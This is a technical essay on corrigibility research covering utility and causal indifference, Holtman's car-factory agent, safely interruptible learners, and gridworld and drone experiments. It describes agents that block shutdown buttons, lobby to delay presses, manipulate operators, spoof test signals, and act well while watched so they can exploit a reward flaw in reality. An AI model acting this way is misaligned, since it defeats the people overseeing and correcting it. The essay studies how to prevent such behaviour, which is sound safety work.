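With ε at 0.01, the agent keeps 1% of its shutdown utility after a press. Its utility after a press is still 100 if it included the stop function, but 100.1 − 10 = 90.1 if it did not. When the chance of a press is 30%, leaving out the stop function has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100.1 + 0.3 × 90.1 = 97.1, which is less than 100, so the agent includes it. The two options are equal when the chance of a press is 1%, and below that the agent leaves the stop function out again.

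The drawback is that the agent is no longer indifferent to the press. Once the cranes are running without a stop function, it loses 10 points if the button is pressed, so if the chance of a press is 30%, it would give up as many as 3 points to prevent one. Worse, it could plan from the start to leave out the stop function and block the button. If blocking the button uses up less than 0.1 points, this plan is worth more than 100 points and beats building the cranes properly. A fully indifferent agent would also have left out the stop function, but it would not have blocked the button.

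### When indifference is enough for obedience

How much has to go right before utility indifference produces an agent that people can stop? Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, answer this with a formal model in which an AI system acts, a human may ask it to shut down, and the system acts again. They look for three properties:

- *Obedience:* the system shuts down when asked, along with any subagents.
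- *Vigilance:* the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
- *Caution:* shutting the system down would not leave the human below a neutral level of welfare on average.

Without caution, a system could obey every shutdown request and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ask for it. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties does the human no harm on average.

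They then prove that utility indifference produces a weaker version of this under four conditions, provided that the shutdown utility penalises disobedience heavily enough:

1. Any early behaviour that is best for the task, assuming no press, leaves the human vigilant.
2. Any such behaviour also leaves the system some way to obey a press.
3. Whatever the system does, a press and no press both remain possible.
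4. Shutdown meets the caution requirement whatever the system does.

The building site example violates condition 2 because the best behaviour for the task leaves cranes that nobody can stop. Condition 1 assumes much of what a designer hopes to prove, and Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption.

The result is weaker because it covers only the presses that can happen given how the system behaves. If nobody ever works in the warehouse on Sundays, a robot that would ignore a Sunday press still counts as weakly obedient. If the supervisor then starts coming in on Sundays, the robot will ignore the button when she presses it. Full obedience means that the robot shuts down even if something outside the model forces a press at an arbitrary moment. Utility indifference cannot guarantee this, because it judges the agent's later actions by an average over the presses it expects, and a press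 with zero probability does not affect that average. Carey and Everitt prove that, among systems facing humans who stay vigilant, only fully obedient ones are sure to remain under control after a change in what people want and how they behave.

### Preparing for a press without influencing it

Causal indifference, the variant that prepares equally for both positions of the button, repairs the neglect. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent chooses the behaviour that maximises

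E[R_N | do(no press)] + E[R_S | do(press)].

R_N and R_S correspond to the task and shutdown utilities, and "do" means that the button's state is set counterfactually rather than observed. On the building site, including the stop function scores 100 + 0 = 100, and leaving it out scores 100.1 − 1,000 = −899.9, so the agent includes it. The agent also has no reason to block the button, because the probability of a press does not appear in the formula. Under the ε adjustment, however, an agent with dangerous cranes could protect its score by making a press less likely.

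The idea came up early, in the comments on So8res (2014), *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, where Nate Soares (So8res) presented the corrigibility paper. The commenter lackofcheese proposed an agent that picks its first action as though it will have to shut down with a fixed probability, whatever it observes. Soares restated this as an intervention on the button and thought it seemed to meet all five requirements, though he expected undesirable properties to turn up.

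Carey and Everitt's theorem for causal indifference has weaker conditions than the one for utility indifference. It requires that some obedient behaviour exists, whereas the utility indifference theorem requires that obedience remain possible after every task-optimal start. The causal indifference theorem also guarantees full obedience, so the robot would stop on a Sunday. It still assumes that the resulting agent keeps the human vigilant and satisfies caution.

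The penalty for disobedience may have to be enormous, however. In the proof, it exceeds twice the best achievable task value divided by the chance of disobedience, for every behaviour that carries such a chance. If the best task value is 100 and some behaviour leads to disobedience one time in a thousand, the penalty has to be above 200,000. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of a faulty cable is then worth 0.2 points to the agent, so an agent that could gain 0.1 points by making better cranes will give up twice that to check its wiring. This is a milder form of the "at all costs" problem. If the penalty is too small, the agent may neglect obedience. In lackofcheese's example, an AI decides it must take over the world in order to save it, starts building an army of subagents, and judges that making them obedient is not worth the added risk of failure. He suggested a shutdown utility that penalises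 large failures much more than small ones.

Armstrong found another weakness in the same discussion. Suppose the button is certain to be pressed, and somebody offers the agent a deal in which it pays one point now and receives two if the button's signal reads "not pressed". The agent accepts and loses a point, because its formula includes an imagined world in which the signal reads that way. If the deal depends instead on whether humans physically push the button, the agent can refuse, since forcing the signal to a different value does not change what the humans did. So8res agreed that this was a problem. The obvious fix is to make the agent believe that nobody can base a decision on the signal, but he called this hacky and hard to set up.

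### An obedient agent with a misled operator

Neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the operator is as likely to want shutdown as not. If the agent doesn't interfere, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. But the agent can first manipulate the operator, who may then fail to ask. Manipulation also gets the agent a little extra task reward.

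Under both methods, the system chooses to manipulate the operator and then obey whatever the operator says. It manipulates for the extra reward, not to prevent a press, and ignores how this affects whether the button is pressed, as the designers intended. The operator gets −1/4 on average, but would have gotten 0 by shutting the system down at the start.

The intervention removes the agent's reason to deceive its supervisor, but also its reason to report problems. If something outside the agent's influence sets the button, telling the supervisor about a cracked crane brake cannot change whether the button goes down. A report that takes a minute's work has no benefit in the formula, even if the supervisor would have pressed the button as soon as they read it.

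### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Koen Holtman kept the compensating correction but changed the model of the agent. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and after the sixth step they press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2 points. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It has perfect knowledge of its small world, so its choices reflect the reward rule rather than the limits of its learning.

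Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. When each lobbying step postpones the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never happens during the factory's lifetime. Holtman's correction, calculated at the moment of the press, adds the value of continuing with the old reward and subtracts the value an agent with only the new reward could obtain from the same situation. With this correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, without lobbying, at every level of lobbying power shown.

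Holtman argues that the 2015 result on neglect partly reflects a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so their agent has nothing to protect. In the factory, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent can edit it. The agent protects the part that applies after a press. If it edited that part so that it would keep building petrol cars, each later step would bring −20 points instead of 10 by the original measure. The correction subtracts what an unedited agent could have earned, so the loss of 30 points per step does not cancel, and the agent refuses the edit.

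The same holds for deleting the correction, but only up to a point. A successor without the correction would waste capacity on lobbying, which gives the agent some reason to keep it. When a visitor offers free petrol cars in return for deleting it, the agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six.

Equipment is different, because an unedited agent could not earn anything from a broken electric assembly line either. Both sides of the calculation fall by the same amount and the loss cancels, as it does with the cranes. In one simulation, a process will destroy the electric line at step 10 unless the agent gives up one petrol car at step 3. The uncorrected agent gives up the car, but the corrected agent does not, and it stands idle after the line breaks down.

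Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points for every step in which an agent with only the post-press reward could no longer earn at least 5 points. The penalty applies before the press and in the imagined continuation that the correction uses afterwards, so the agent cannot escape it by changing when the press happens. With the penalty, the agent gives up the petrol car and saves the electric line. The penalty also solves a version of the building-site problem in which the agent can build a second petrol line run by a subagent. If stoppable and unstoppable subagents are equally easy to build, an agent with only the correction is indifferent between them, while the penalised agent builds the stoppable one.

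The penalty covers only what the post-press reward measures. A subagent that makes petrol engines but never a whole car incurs no penalty, so the design does not require it to have a stop function. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their subagents anyway, because their plans may change and a subagent they can redirect is more useful. That seems plausible for a subagent whose work may change, but much less so for a simple machine that will always do the same job. Penalising every unstoppable subagent would require defining what counts as one. Holtman imagines an agent that subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for fun. The agent can end the subsidy after a press, but it is unclear whether it should also have to stop the members from carrying on with their own money.

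Holtman claims that the design meets all five of the 2015 requirements, plus a sixth about maintaining what shutdown needs. The formal proofs show that the agent follows the right reward before and after a press. The claim about subagents relies on expecting agents to want control, and the claim about the button relies on physical security. In the simulations, the agent leaves the button alone if disabling it would reduce that step's output by 1%, but presses or disables it if doing so would raise output by 1%, so designers have to make sure that the agent never gains from tampering.

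The agent is also indifferent to how long people take to discover that petrol cars are harmful. Holtman presents this as a safety advantage, since the agent will not obstruct the discovery. But the agent will not help people make the discovery either, so this repair also leaves them uninformed.

### Neglect in a reward module

None of these works covers a brain-like AGI, so applying them to one is an extrapolation. The module's reward correction at a press subtracts the critic's estimate for the shutdown state, so it can grow in the same way as the correction for the cranes. Suppose the parcel robot programs a helper cart, and leaving out the cart's stop function saves it a tenth of a parcel. The module takes away 30 points if the cart is still moving after a press. A critic that has learned this puts the shutdown state at −30, so the correction rises from 100 to 130.1. After losing the 30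 points, the robot ends up with 100.1 instead of 100, so it still gains by leaving out the stop function.

The designers could instead subtract a fixed value for a clean shutdown. If that value is 0 and the module gives a reward of 100.1, the moving cart reduces the robot's total after a press to 70.1. This gives the robot a reason to build the cart properly. But if a badly built cart already exists, it also gives the robot a reason to prevent the press, as the ε adjustment would.

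Holtman found a way to exploit the subtraction that could also apply to the module. The factory agent can build a device that wrecks electric production whenever it detects an agent with only the post-press reward. Such an agent exists only in the calculation, so the device never wrecks anything, but it lowers the value that the correction subtracts. Holtman's improved correction removes this incentive by keeping the full reward function during the imagined shutdown. In the module, a critic that underestimates the reward after shutdown would have a similar effect. If the robot will receive 20 points for parking but the critic predicts 0, the module adds 100 points instead of 80, and the robot receives 120 in total. Further learning would correct the critic, but only if the module keeps training it until the robot has parked.

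### What the module can sense

Another possible repair is to reward the robot directly for keeping its button working. In the comments on the 2014 post, Lackofcheese suggested that when nobody presses the button, the agent's score should include the shutdown utility expected after a press. Another commenter, Karl, pointed out that the agent would then arrange a press after bad news about its task and prevent one after bad news about shutdown.

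A simpler reward avoids this. The module could send a test pulse through the receiver every hour and issue a point if the right reply comes back. The critic's estimate would include the points from future tests, so a reward correction based on that estimate would make up for the points the robot misses after a press. The points would then give it no reason to delay a press. Holtman's penalty continues in the imagined future for the same reason.

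What such a reward can protect depends on what the module can detect:

| Problem | Can the module detect it? |
|---|---|
| A cut or jammed signal | Yes, if the control room sends a regular signal and the module checks for it |
| A cart that ignores the button | Only if the designers have registered the cart and fitted it with a sensor |
| A copy on another computer | No, except perhaps as unusual network traffic |
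| A supervisor locked out of the control room | No, if the signal continues |

The wire is the easiest part to protect. Holtman proposes that the operators keep sending the agent permission to continue, signed with a secret key, and that the agent treat a missing message as a button press. A cut cable would then stop the robot instead of freeing it. The robot would also stop if it entered the shielded aisle from the discussion of Carey's detour, because the signal could not reach it there. It could still forge the messages, but only by breaking the encryption or stealing the key. The drawback is that a power cut in the control room would also stop every robot in the warehouse.

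Copies are harder to handle, because the learned part holds the desires and could in principle run without the module. A copy that included the module would stop when the messages stopped, but one without it would keep whatever desires it had when it was made and would have no code to check for messages.

The test reward also gives the robot a reason to look for loopholes, which is an objection Soares and colleagues raise to penalties. The robot might find, for example, that a small transmitter can return the right reply after it has removed the cable. Soares and colleagues compare this kind of patch to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. The size of the reward is again a problem. Holtman tests a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, which raises the smallest bribe the agent will accept from 6 cars to 5,006. But he warns that an agent with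 too large a penalty might work hard to guard against giant meteorites, and that anyone could extort a couple of cars from it with a barely credible threat.

### Asking the world model about a press

Causal indifference would need no reward for hourly tests, but it needs an estimate of what would happen if someone pressed the button now. A learned world model can simulate a press, but it has learned from ordinary presses, which tend to come when something has gone wrong. Its simulation may therefore include a jammed conveyor or an angry supervisor. These are conditions that a press would be evidence of, while the formula requires only what the press would cause.

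Random presses would separate the two. In the warehouse, a random number generator could press the button now and then, regardless of what the robot was doing, and a predictor could learn from those presses alone how well a shutdown would go. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same method in their concert example. One of their repairs counts the reward for drinks only for guests whom a human happens to check, and bases it on whether the guest has valid identification. The robot can't influence who gets checked or how old anyone is, so handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase its reward.

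The module could then score each plan by adding the learned part's estimates of the reward if nobody presses the button and the quality of the shutdown if somebody does. No source proposes this, but it would be the closest equivalent of causal indifference in a system like Byrnes's. A plan to leave out the cart's stop function would gain a tenth of a point on the first estimate and lose 30 on the second. Like the correction for imagined presses, this score could work even on a robot that did not want reward.

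The predictor would still learn only from what the module can sense. If the robot copied itself to another computer, random presses in the warehouse would still go smoothly, and the predicted quality of a shutdown would stay high. A planner that searches for high scores from a learned predictor might also exploit the predictor's errors. Lackofcheese asked whether an agent that can only estimate these counterfactual values would make systematic mistakes. So8res agreed that the dependence on one agent's expectations was brittle, and suspected that a second agent with the same utility function, still tied to the first agent's expectations, would seek out situations where those expectations were known to be wrong. Holtman says that his proofs extend to learning agents whose estimates are consistent enough with one another, but a critic and a shutdown predictor trained on different data might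 well disagree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, wrote bluntly in the same discussion about adding corrigibility to a system not designed for it. He said existing methods require a utility function that designers can specify in detail, that stays stable when the agent reflects on it, and that keeps referring to things like the shutdown button as the agent's picture of the world changes. A reward module's hand-written code and wired-in button meet some of these requirements, but the meaning of learned predictions about presses could still drift.

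Random presses also train the robot only to be ready to stop at any time, not to keep the supervisor informed. They don't depend on what the supervisor knows, but a supervisor deciding whether to press the button needs to know that parcels are blocking the fire exit. Carey and Everitt suggest training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, having AI advisers debate those plans, and using tools that inspect a system's internal workings to catch lies. The module could reward the robot for sending a report, but a human or another learned system would have to read the report to judge whether it was true and complete.

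## What repeated shutdowns teach a learning agent

A supervisor who often presses the shutdown button also trains the robot, even unintentionally. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to stop a learning agent from drawing the wrong lesson from these interruptions. Their example is another warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

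The reward function was right and the human had a good reason for every shutdown. The robot still ends up doing the less important job, because it learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the task. A robot with more options might learn to disable the button.

A compensating reward of 1 for each shutdown would make carrying worth 1 again. Orseau and Armstrong instead keep the reward the same and change what a shutdown does. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows a different policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "stop moving" or "walk back inside". The learning algorithm treats the walk back inside as if the robot had chosen it. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the algorithm learns from actions the robot did not choose.

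### Two learning rules

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target

The two algorithms use different targets:

- Q-learning: target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available next;
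- Sarsa: target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of what the agent actually does.

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and walking back inside is worth 0, and that an interruption forces it to walk back half the time. With γ = 1, Q-learning values going outside at 1, the larger of the two numbers, while Sarsa values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the next action in Sarsa's target, which is normally the one the agent takes, with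 one drawn from the agent's own policy. They call this version Safe Sarsa.

*Indifference and compensatory rewards* applies its compensation rule to interruptions like these. An interruption changes the agent's policy but not its reward, and an off-policy agent's value estimates do not depend on the policy it follows. The agent's expected value is therefore the same before and after the interruption, so the compensation is zero.

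This works only if the interruption replaces the robot's actions. If the human instead cuts the power, the robot has no next action, so the Q-learning target has no next-action values to maximize over. Going outside then leads to a state worth 0 half the time, and Q-learning's estimate for going outside becomes 0.5, the same as Sarsa's. Richard Möhn saw something like this in an informal test with a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each interruption ended the episode as soon as the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left under both algorithms, from −0.056 to −0.116 under Sarsa and from −0.074 to −0.160 under Q-learning. Möhn found the data too erratic to support firm conclusions.

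*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes switching the agent's inputs to a simulation when someone presses the shutdown button. In the simulation, the agent carries on working and collecting reward, so it never experiences a loss. The simulation would have to be realistic enough to deceive a brain-like AGI, which has a detailed learned model of the world.

### What the proofs require

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have this property if the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while exploring at random less and less often.

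Interruption therefore can't be certain while the agent is learning. If the human stops the robot every time it tries to carry a box in the rain, it never learns what carrying the box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong have the agent obey a press with probability θ, which rises towards 1. One of their schedules allows θ = 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that state. If someone presses the button on every visit, the robot ignores about 19 of the first 100 presses, and it still has a 1% chance of ignoring the press on the ten-thousandth visit. Under a variant of the schedule, the robot ignores fewer presses but has less room to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

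Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume, for simplicity, that the chance of an interruption depends only on the agent's current state. They say that most of their results do not need this assumption. People do not decide to interrupt this way, and *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human interventions, models the decision as depending on the robot's progress over time. The assumption would matter more for a critic that has to predict button presses, because the same situation can be safe early in a job and likely to bring a press after ten minutes without progress.

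Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an ideal planner that no computer could run. It has a list of all computable deterministic worlds, picks the first one that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best plan for that world. Occasionally it acts at random for a while, which can reveal that it picked the wrong world. If it obeys a press at time step t with probability θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), its behaviour approaches the best uninterrupted behaviour, on average over time. It would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. They offer this planner as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

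The counterexample depends on the proof treating interruptions as part of the agent's own behaviour. The planner's model describes how the world responds to its actions, and the planner assumes that it will choose all its later actions itself.

The same assumption makes a utility-indifferent agent bet that it won't be shut down. If an operator stops the robot every night at two o'clock, the robot ought to finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no more interruptions has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong say this case may require a completely different solution.

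### Tests on simple agents

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test of these predictions. An agent crosses a grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. On the way it has to pass a tile that half the time holds it in place until the episode ends, after 100 steps. It can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports scores of 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour. An interruption brings the score to about −100, so the direct route averages about −29, and an agent that maximises reward should press the button.

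Leike and colleagues trained two deep-learning agents for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The on-policy agent, A2C, learned to disable the tile. The off-policy agent, Rainbow, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow's result required the code to record the action it carried out during an interruption, rather than the one it proposed. The agent proposed moving left towards the goal, and the tile made it move up into a wall instead. If the code had recorded the move left, Rainbow's data would have included moves left that got it stuck. A reward module that overrides the robot's motors would therefore also have to send the learned part the action the motors carried out.

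Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to on-policy versus off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this is not quite right. They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the complete policy that earns the most reward. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the next action the agent actually carries out, while "virtual Sarsa" uses one drawn from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet in theory it ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

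Besides the off-switch grid, they designed a task in which a supervisor checks the agent's policy. The agent chooses whether to do a job in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the job properly earns 0 points in the simulation or 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward instead earns one point more. Before a real job, the supervisor checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abandon the real job, and it loses 3 points. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

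| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Preferred place to work | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

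On the supervision task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well in the simulation so that it could exploit the reward function's flaw in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least because the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are still preferable, since the supervisor can learn of the flaw from their failures.

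An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself if that damage also works by changing its actions. In another grid, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which leave the off switch alone, drink the whisky. The other two algorithms, which disable the switch, avoid it. Designers can avoid this problem if they can decide which changes count as overrides and which count as part of the world. For the parcel robot, a reward module could mark the actions that the button imposes and let the robot learn about a worn gripper in the usual way.

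*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) have since returned to the off-switch grid with language models. In the first, the agent receives a written description of the grid that never mentions safety, and it has to discover from experience what is dangerous. This tests whether a language model can work out an unstated rule, but we can learn little from it about how an override affects a critic's estimates.

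### Learning from other agents' interruptions

A robot can also learn from interruptions to other robots. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for driving too close but gains more by keeping up its speed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's controls still work, but he is now afraid to use them if there is snow on the road.

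Giving each car a learning rule that is safe for a single agent would not be enough. Adam doesn't interrupt Bob's car, so its learning rule treats the braking as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if every agent sees the actions of all the others and learns the value of each combination, using a rule such as Q-learning. Agents that learn only about their own actions fail even in a simple game where two agents earn a point if they make the same choice. If interruptions keep forcing one agent's choice, the other learns to respond to the forced choice.

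Their repair signals every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and all the agents discard what they observed during that step. Discarding data can also mislead an agent. If it loses every record of reaching a certain place, for example, it will learn that it cannot get there. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this does not happen if interruptions affect only which actions the agents take and not what those actions lead to. The paper reports no experiments. In a warehouse with several brain-like robots, each reward module would have to receive every robot's stop signal, and each learned part would have to discard what it observed while any robot was stopped. That is much harder for a robot with a memory and a world model than for one with a table of values.

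### Taking over again

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied how interruptions affect an agent with memory. They trained simulated drones to fly past ten other aircraft to a destination, with patchy information about where those aircraft were. The drones needed memory, since a version without it succeeded only about 10% of the time even with three other aircraft. A simulated supervisor then took over the steering for one or two seconds and handed it back. The researchers compared each interrupted flight with an otherwise identical flight without the interruption, and excluded collisions during or just after the override.

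In 15% of the pairs, the standard drone crashed after an interruption but not without one. In 23%, it failed a mission it would otherwise have completed. The override contributed to these failures by moving the drone off course and by changing its memory. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into a drone on the undisturbed course, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory at the handover made things worse. One interruption of 20 time steps caused 48% of missions to fail, compared with about 30% for four interruptions of five steps each.

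Three designs that gave the drone information about the interruption did better, and the best reduced these collisions by about 74%. Conrad and colleagues conclude that a safe interruption does not guarantee a safe return to normal operation. Similarly, even if the parcel robot stopped without resisting, when the supervisor switches it back on it might continue with a plan based on where the carts were an hour ago.

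The drones' training also shows how an interruption can affect one part of an agent and not another. The critic learned from steps in which the supervisor was steering, but the part that chooses actions did not learn directly from them. The critic's estimates therefore reflected flights with interruptions, while the drone got no direct credit or blame for manoeuvres it had not chosen.

### Which learner a brain-like agent resembles

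Neuroscience does not settle whether a brain-like AGI would learn more like Q-learning or more like Sarsa. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger whose release appears to signal reward prediction errors. Sarsa and Q-learning predict different dopamine signals when an animal chooses between several options. Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013) noted in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity* that recordings of dopamine neurons had led to contradictory interpretations. Recordings in a later paper, *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, clearly favoured Sarsa after a task's rule changed, but the paper describes the wider evidence as mixed.

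There is also a theoretical reason to expect off-policy learning in brains. Several regions control behaviour in parallel, so each has to learn from actions that another chose. *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022) models the basal ganglia, structures involved in choosing actions, with dopamine signalling both the prediction error and how unexpected an action was. With the second signal, the model approximates Q-learning. Without it, the model cannot learn anything from behaviour that is entirely under outside control. A reward module that stops the robot's motors would put the learned part in a similar position to a brain region that did not choose the current action, as when a person jumps back from a snake by reflex.

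Engineers could use a different rule from the brain's, but the standard critic, which supplies the shutdown correction's estimate of lost reward, is on-policy. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* explains that such a critic estimates a situation's value as if the agent will keep behaving as it did during training. If the agent was stopped 30% of the time during training without compensation, the critic's estimates are lower as a result. The parcel robot resembles Sarsa in this respect, which is why it needs a correction.

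An off-policy critic would not be enough, because a brain-like agent also plans. Suppose engineers give the box-carrying robot a Q-learning critic, which learns nothing about the interruptions and values being outside at 1. The robot's world model has learned from many trips, and it predicts that someone will make the robot walk back inside on half of future trips. A planner that uses this prediction values going outside at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot stays inside and sorts boxes.

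The ideal planner avoids this because it assumes that it will choose all its own actions. Engineers could try to build the same assumption into a brain-like planner, but a learned world model would predict the robot's behaviour, including under an override. They would have to stop the planner from using those predictions without also hiding, say, the fact that the supervisor is standing in the aisle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges. A reward module with direct control of the motors would follow that advice, but the planner could still learn to predict when the module will use that control.

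Continual learning adds a difficulty, because the proofs describe what happens in the limit, as exploration fades and the agent comes to obey nearly every press. A robot in a warehouse that keeps getting new shelves, products and supervisors never reaches that limit, and if it has to keep exploring, it also has to keep ignoring some presses.

The shutdown correction can work even if the robot predicts presses and takes them into account. If the robot wants reward and expects each shutdown to bring a reward of 1, its planner again values going outside at 1. However, the critic now determines the size of that reward, so errors in the critic become errors in the robot's incentives.

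### When the critic is wrong

The correction formula lets us calculate the effect of these errors, although nobody appears to have published or tested such a calculation. Suppose that continuing is actually worth 100 points, that the state after a shutdown is worth nothing, and that when the button is pressed, the module gives a reward equal to the critic's current estimate.

If the critic expects 120 points from a day that actually earns 100, a press brings 20 points more than carrying on. The prediction error at the press is still 120 − 120 = 0, so it doesn't reveal the overestimate. On a day without a press, the error is 100 − 120 = −20, which weakens whatever the robot did that day. Behaviour that leads to a press isn't weakened, so over time the robot drifts towards getting itself stopped. If the critic expects 80, a day without a press produces an error of +20 and strengthens what the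 robot did, while a day with a press still produces no error. The robot then drifts towards avoiding presses.

As before, a corrected press leaves the estimate unchanged, so learning reduces the error only on days without one. Let e be the error in the estimate and α the fraction of it that the critic corrects on such a day. If the chance of a press is p, the average error after one day is

p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − α)e = [1 − α(1 − p)]e.

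The error therefore shrinks at only (1 − p) times the normal rate, and it never shrinks if someone presses the button every day. The table starts with an estimate that is 20 points too high and uses α = 0.1.

| Chance of a press each day | Days until the average error halves | Average error after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 69 | 14.8 |
| 100% | Never | 20 |

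The table treats p as fixed, but the robot's behaviour can change it. A robot with an estimate of 120 has a reason to seek presses, and the more it gets, the longer the error lasts. If it raises the chance of a press from 30% to 90%, the time needed to halve the error rises from 10 days to 69. A robot whose estimate is too low avoids presses, so it works more days without interruption and soon learns that carrying on is worth 100. But if it has jammed the receiver in the meantime, the supervisor still cannot stop it.

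A critic makes a separate estimate for each kind of situation, and its errors will last longest where presses are most common. Its estimate for when the robot is alone in an aisle soon settles at 100, but an initial estimate of 120 for when the supervisor is standing at the button can remain for months, because she nearly always presses it. The robot then has a lasting reason to bring her to the button. This effect would be weaker if the critic generalised from the aisle to situations where the supervisor is present, as a neural network probably would to some extent. The second predictor described earlier, which pauses its training at each press, has the same weakness because it also learns nothing from presses.

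Frequent presses also make the estimate slower to follow real changes. Suppose business growth raises the value of a full day by 1 point every day. With α = 0.1, the critic's estimate eventually lags about 10 points behind if nobody presses the button. If the chance of a press is p, the average lag is 1/[0.1 × (1 − p)], or about 14 points at p = 30% and 100 points at p = 90%. The robot would receive too little reward at every press for as long as the growth continued, and its planner might detect this before the critic did.

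A critic can be accurate about every day it observes and still produce the wrong correction. Suppose the conveyor is faulty on 20% of days, and the supervisor can see this on a camera but the robot can't. A normal day is worth 110 points and a faulty one 60, so the average is 100. If the supervisor presses the button on exactly the faulty days, the robot completes only normal days, and the critic learns to predict 110. The module then gives the robot 110 points at each press, 50 more than it would have earned by carrying on. The supervisor has the same role here as the arm in the example of the coin and the arm, and the correction makes risky plans attractive for the same reason.

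The repair is also similar. The module could ignore a few presses at random, so that the robot works through some of the faulty days and the critic can learn that a day with a press is worth only 60. Orseau and Armstrong's agents ignore some presses for a similar reason, to find out what would have happened. But this could be very slow. If the supervisor presses the button every five days and the module ignores one press in a hundred, the module ignores one press every 500 days on average. With α = 0.1, the critic needs about seven ignored presses to halve its error, which would take nearly ten years. A critic that learns from one or two examples, as Byrnes expects, would need far fewer. Even so, a supervisor who sees the robot rolling towards a colleague needs every press to work, so the module could safely ignore presses only during drills.

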